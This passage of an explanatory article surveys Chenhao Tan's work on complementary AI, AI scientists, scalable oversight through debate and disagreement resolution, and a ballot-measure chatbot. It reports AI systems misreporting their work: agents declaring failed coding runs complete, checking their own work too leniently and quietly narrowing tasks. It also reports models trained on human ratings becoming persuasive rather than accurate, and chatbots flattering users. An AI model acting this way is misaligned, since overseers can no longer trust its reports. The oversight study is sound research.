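The majority vote is the study's only evidence of complementary performance on average, and that evidence is weak. The vote beat the AI by four points in the first round, a barely significant difference, and did not beat it in the second. Having eight radiologists read every scan would also be expensive.

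Larger studies by other researchers had similar results. In a study of 61 radiologists from 17 countries, summarized in Consultant360's *Multinational Study*, AI assistance improved prostate cancer diagnosis, but the AI alone outperformed the assisted radiologists. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in diagnostic performance with and without AI.

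Radiologists may become less reluctant to accept an AI's findings as they gain experience with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Tan (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the flags were correct, because radiologists who had stopped checking would also reject fewer.

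### Complementary AI

In February 2023 Tan received a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scholars. In the University of Chicago's article *DSI Assistant Professor Chenhao Tan Receives Sloan Research Fellowship*, he said that much AI research tries to emulate what people can do, while he was more interested in "extending what people can do". For example, an AI might identify questions that people usually forget to ask and prompt them to ask those. In his 2024 talk, Tan compared a person to a puzzle piece whose shape researchers must know before they can build an AI that fits it.

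He and the sociologist James Evans turned this idea into a research initiative at the DSI called Complementary AI. They argued that pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches human intelligence in all areas, leads to machines that replace people. They thought AI should instead make up for people's blind spots and extend their senses, skills and imagination. Tan told the University of Chicago that he wanted complementary AI to become the ultimate vision for the field, "competing with and (hopefully) displacing AGI".

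The initiative probably launched in 2023 or 2024. The announcement is undated, but Tan was still an assistant professor when the university wrote it. The initiative seems to have been renamed Novel Intelligence since then. The university now lists Evans and Tan as co-directors of Novel Intelligence, and Evans and Duede also use that name to describe Evans's position.

The lab's results suggest an objection to building AI that complements people. If an AI does a task better alone than a person does with its help, the person is making the outcome worse, and automating the task would be more sensible. As AI improves, this could become true of more tasks, leaving few where complementary AI would be useful.

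Evans and Tan can reply that the prostate AI was not complementary in their sense. Its developers trained it to do the radiologists' own job, so overlap between the two is unsurprising. Evans has in mind AI that is less like people. In *Are We Making AI Too Human?*, an episode of the university's podcast Big Brains, he spoke of "cognitive aliens" whose memory and senses go beyond human experience, and said that large language models lack any new sense of this kind. Tan has also argued against full automation because models can rely on accidental patterns in their data and cause harm.

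The reply is more convincing for scientific discovery, where a new way of seeing could be valuable in itself, than for diagnosis. A hospital can compare an AI's diagnoses with biopsy results. If the AI is consistently more accurate than people on the hospital's own patients, accidental patterns are a reason to monitor it, but not necessarily to let a less accurate person overrule it. The case for complementary AI also depends on systems that researchers have yet to build. A machine with senses that people lack would make explanations harder, because people would have few intuitions about what it perceives.

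### Machines that talk back

Tan also runs the Communication and Intelligence group, which studies what happens to communication when machines take part in it, with two Chicago colleagues, Ari Holtzman and Mina Lee. Tan and Holtzman organized the University of Chicago's *Symposium on Communication & Intelligence*, a one-day meeting on October 18, 2024. They asked whether machines that communicate can help people communicate better, or whether such machines erode and bias human communication. In their call for posters, they granted that "automation will happen inevitably" and asked where the opportunities for symbiosis were.

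The speakers included Claire Cardie of Cornell, who discussed long-standing NLP problems that language models had not solved, and Chi Wang, the founder of AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents. A panel debated whether language systems should be transparent tools or collaborators.

The NLP researcher He He gave the talk closest to Tan's own work. She presented evidence that training language models on human ratings of their answers, as developers often do, can make the answers more persuasive without making them more accurate, and therefore harder for people to check.

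## AI in science and in democracy: work and positions since 2025

Tan remains an associate professor at the University of Chicago, and the UChicago Data Science Institute lists him as faculty co-director of Novel Intelligence. Since 2025, much of his work has focused on which research tasks scientists should hand over to AI. He has also returned to an earlier subject, political argument, through work on a chatbot for voters.

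### The case against autonomous AI scientists

In October 2025 Tan published the essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, which he later expanded into a paper. Several groups, including the company Sakana AI, were building systems to do research by themselves, from hypothesis to finished paper. Tan thought these groups were wrong to assume that more automation meant faster progress.

His argument starts from the claim that discoveries have no value in themselves, and that what counts as an important problem or a breakthrough depends on what people need and care about.

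He then argues that resources limit science more than intelligence does. If AI wrote millions of papers and a few contained breakthroughs, scientists might never find those few, because they can read only a limited number. Laboratory experiments and fieldwork would be as expensive as before, and there would be more hypotheses to test. Tan cites the "production-progress paradox", the observation that the number of papers has risen dramatically while progress has stayed constant or slowed. So someone has to decide which proposals to fund, which experiments to run and which papers to read.

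According to Tan, these choices "can't be delegated to machines", because they depend on personal goals, ethics and collective priorities. Even if an AI chose well, nobody could hold it accountable, whereas a scientist who publishes a result has to answer for it.

That leaves people with two roles. As selectors, they decide which ideas to pursue or drop at every stage of a project. As evaluators, they gather the information for those decisions, for instance by checking whether a hypothesis is new or whether the code contains errors. AI can do most of the production, but Tan warns against handing over the understanding too. He compares that to using a forklift at the gym, which lifts the weights without making anyone stronger.

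The premise about human values is a good reason for people to set the aims of science, but it does not establish that they should also choose the experiments. A funder could set an aim, such as a cheaper battery, and let an AI choose every experiment. Accountability does not rule this out either, since the head of a laboratory already answers for choices that students make. To argue that people should keep making these choices themselves, Tan also needs to show that they choose better than AI or that they would lose something important if they stopped. The forklift comparison is an argument for the second claim.

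### Hypogenic.ai and NeuriCo

The essay also introduced Hypogenic.ai, a website that Tan built with Haokun Liu. In its IdeaHub, scientists rate and discuss research ideas written by people or by AI. An assistant helps them develop new ideas, which they can share or keep private. Tan hoped that a record of who had proposed or recognized a good idea early would change how scientists get credit.

In *Literature Meets Data*, a 2025 paper with three co-authors, Liu and Tan had already worked on generating hypotheses. Tan uses data and published research to steer the inventiveness behind AI hallucinations, rather than trying to eliminate it.

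Hypogenic also runs a weekly competition in which AI agents carry out the winning ideas, as *EvoScientist* (2026) describes. ChicagoHAI's agent system is *NeuriCo*, by Liu and Tan. The name is short for "Neural Co-Scientist" and a nod to the physicist Enrico Fermi. A user supplies a title, a field and a hypothesis, such as that language models can distinguish causes from correlations. The agents search the literature, look for datasets, design and run experiments, and can write up the results as a paper. With a single command, a user can have the agents turn an idea from IdeaHub into a finished paper without stopping to ask for permission.

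This is closer to an autonomous AI scientist than one would expect from the essay. People choose the idea and can judge the paper, but Tan had described selection as continuous, and in a run like this nobody decides halfway through that the idea is not worth pursuing. The developers designed the agents to create synthetic data when they can't find real data, and to always go on to the experiments.

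Over 20 weeks of the competition, the lab ran its agents 180 times on more than 60 machine learning ideas. *NeuriCo*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, reported that the agents were good at summarizing literature and selecting data, and honestly reported null results, but that they "cannot judge research quality". That may be true of the models, but the system was designed always to proceed, so they had little chance to show good judgment about when to stop.

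The lab is also automating some evaluation. In talks announced in the University of Chicago's *Science in the Age of AI* (2026) and the University of Notre Dame's *Science in the Age of AI* (2026), Tan repeated that scientists would "increasingly play the role of selector and evaluator". He also described using AI to evaluate research on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates such research by running its code, which human reviewers often skip because they lack time or complete instructions. MechEvalAgent agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time and found concrete problems that people had overlooked. The researchers want people to go on judging novelty and contribution, which they think human reviewers do well.

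Another experiment, Agent4Science, is a social network for AI agents. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, the agents share and review papers and debate with each other, while people configure and direct them. It is uncertain whether discussion will improve their research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one study in which teams of agents did worse than their best member, and another in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

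### The essay after a year of progress

AI has since proved major theorems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November 2026. Neither is a direct counterexample to Tan's argument, because he expected AI to take over production, and mathematicians had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as an important problem long before.

The evidence about selection fits Tan's position less well. He uses "selection" to mean deciding which experiments deserve limited resources, and some agents now make such decisions themselves. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a tree of possible research plans and uses the results so far and the remaining budget to decide which branch to try next. The agent did as well as or better than AutoResearch, an existing system, with fewer attempts and the same resources. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents beat the reproduced method from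 a published paper in 84 percent of attempts when asked to improve a method, and in 74 percent when asked to design a new one. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) address the choice of ideas, which they define as judging and proposing ideas with high potential impact.

Agents have done worse at producing research that would satisfy a scientist than at raising a score, where they can find out whether their choices are working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already investigated, and those researchers reviewed the agents' papers. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the methodological choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal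 would. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own work to compare them with.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a broader test, based on 15 papers from US national laboratories. The scientists who wrote them proposed follow-up studies, and agents tried to carry these out, so people had already chosen what to study. The results were still unreliable and incomplete. Agents checked their work too leniently, rarely went back after taking a wrong approach, and narrowed the task without being told to.

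Agents can also misjudge whether they have finished. The *Swarms* survey describes a study of ten models in the coding program Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

So the claim that AI cannot select or evaluate now looks too general. AI can allocate research effort well when there is a good measure of success, but it is much less dependable when success is a matter of judgment.

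*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes much the same argument as Tan about the bottleneck: automation makes papers easier to produce, but does not make it easier to decide whether a question matters or an answer is reliable. Fluent but poorly supported papers could use up reviewers' time, computing budgets and access to instruments. Automated selection might also favor problems that are cheap to study and easy to measure over uncertain or long-term work.

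People, too, have trouble selecting ideas, which matters for IdeaHub. The *Swarms* survey summarizes research in which evaluators judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. Ratings of untested ideas may therefore be a poor guide to which ones will work.

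Tan's claim about accountability does not depend on any of these results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI can't lose a professional license, go to prison or compensate anyone it harms. Having a person approve the final result is not enough, because that person may not have reviewed the work. A model's developer may also know about a flaw that its user cannot see. The paper therefore recommends a "responsibility map" for each system, covering everyone from the developer to the funder.

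Institutions could also let automated systems select projects while remaining accountable themselves. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes that every rule such a system uses to rank projects should have an institutional owner and a record of changes. People would then answer for the priorities without choosing each experiment. This addresses much of Tan's argument about values, but not his worry about understanding.

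An answer to that worry has to allow for AI being the better scientist. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes this assumption and still defends human understanding and direction, based on an account of why science exists. Tan's forklift comparison supports the same conclusion. The comparison is most convincing where people want to understand something for its own sake, and less so for a cancer drug, which patients would want even if no scientist understood how the AI had found it.

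### Resolving disagreements between stronger models

Tan's evaluator has to check work that may be too difficult to evaluate, a problem known as scalable oversight. One well-known proposal is debate, which Tan also covers in his course on language models. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Proponents hope that it is easier to refute a lie than to defend one. But the systems are trying to persuade the judge, who may not know enough to spot a convincing false argument.

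*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested letting AI systems revise their positions. Current and former members of Tan's lab worked on the paper together. Shi Feng is now at George Washington University, and Chen works on Microsoft AI's Super Intelligence team.

In their protocol, two strong models called consultants first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the point on which the disagreement depends, such as a premise or a step in the reasoning. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, which debate does not allow, and writes a new argument. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

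If the judge accepts any answer the consultants agree on, its accuracy is roughly

P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right one of two competing answers. In debate they always still disagree, so accuracy is just q, which is one half for a judge who knows nothing. Letting the consultants agree makes the judge's weakness matter less, but only helps if they usually agree on the truth.

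The researchers tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: GPQA, which covers graduate-level science; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. As one baseline, a judge answered alone. In another, called double consultancy, it read arguments that the consultants had written without seeing each other's. These are the average accuracies:

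| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and consultants, and the gain was statistically significant in eight of those. Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random.

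Always accepting the more accurate consultant's answer would have worked slightly better overall than disagreement resolution. A judge would have to know which consultant was more accurate, but a few questions with known answers might be enough to find out. With GPT-4o and Claude, even reading two independent arguments worked better than letting the models confer.

The biggest failure was on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude began with the right answer on 63.6 percent of the questions on which it and GPT-4o disagreed, but after the two had discussed them, GPT-4o-mini was right on only 38.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may be hard to follow on very complex questions. But GPT-4o-mini adopted the consultants' shared answer in 363 of 365 cases across the three benchmarks, so it can't have chosen badly often. Claude must have given up a correct answer on about a quarter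 of the disputed Humanity's Last Exam questions.

The consultants' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong answers, because the models usually reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong. The researchers converted "high" confidence into a probability of 0.75 and measured its squared error. A model that reports high confidence therefore scores (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.06 when its answer is right and (0 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.56 when it is wrong. The models' average scores were close to these values, at about 0.1 and 0.5.

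A judge who accepts nearly every consensus provides little oversight, like a worker in Tan's hotel experiments who always copied the predicted label. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the danger of what they call agreement traps, in which both consultants settle on a wrong answer. In a debate, the judge can at least see that the answer is in dispute.

They also assume that the consultants are honest, and argue that dishonest ones would undermine debate just as much. They didn't test this, which is an important gap because exposing lies is the main reason for having a debate. They didn't test human judges either. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse with it than with debate. A scientist checking work in their own field might be more like the stronger judges.

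### A chatbot for ballot measures

Voters also need help deciding on ballot measures they may know little about. In April 2026, Tan's team and collaborators at the Australian National University launched *CivicChats*, a website where voters can look up a measure and discuss it with an AI. The chatbot can search the internet and use vetted information from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

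Users choose among three kinds of conversation. In Q&A mode, the chatbot explains the measure and the main considerations without taking a side. In argumentative mode, it makes a strong case against the user's position. In reflective mode, it asks which values underlie that position and what would change the user's mind. Users can record how they would vote (yes, no or undecided) and update this as they go.

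The team wanted to avoid chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Mourad Heddaya, a doctoral student on the project, said that AI assistants "accept your frame and move too quickly toward a tidy answer". In the argumentative mode, the chatbot does roughly what challengers on ChangeMyView did in Tan's research at Cornell, but its users have not necessarily invited anyone to change their minds.

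The team built CivicEval to check the chatbot's behavior. A separate language model scores whole conversations against rubrics. In the Q&A mode, the chatbot should be evenhanded. In the other two, it should challenge the user, be open about disagreeing and avoid manipulative language. The team also considers the length, speed and tone of the chatbot's replies.

Good scores would not show that voters benefit. The argumentative mode gives people the best case against the side they lean toward, so voters on both sides might switch without understanding the measure better.

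The team's voter study could detect some of this. It compares the three modes with alternatives without a chatbot, and assesses how well people understand the measure and its tradeoffs, how confident they are, and how well they justify their positions. A follow-up after a month tests whether any changes last. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select only the favorable results later. The study was still under way when they announced CivicChats, and they had not reported any results.

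The choice of comparison will matter, because voters already have other sources of information. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a similar preregistered experiment around California's November 2024 referendums. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot based on the official voter guide or to a traditional digital guide, so they were comparing the chatbot with something voters could have read anyway.
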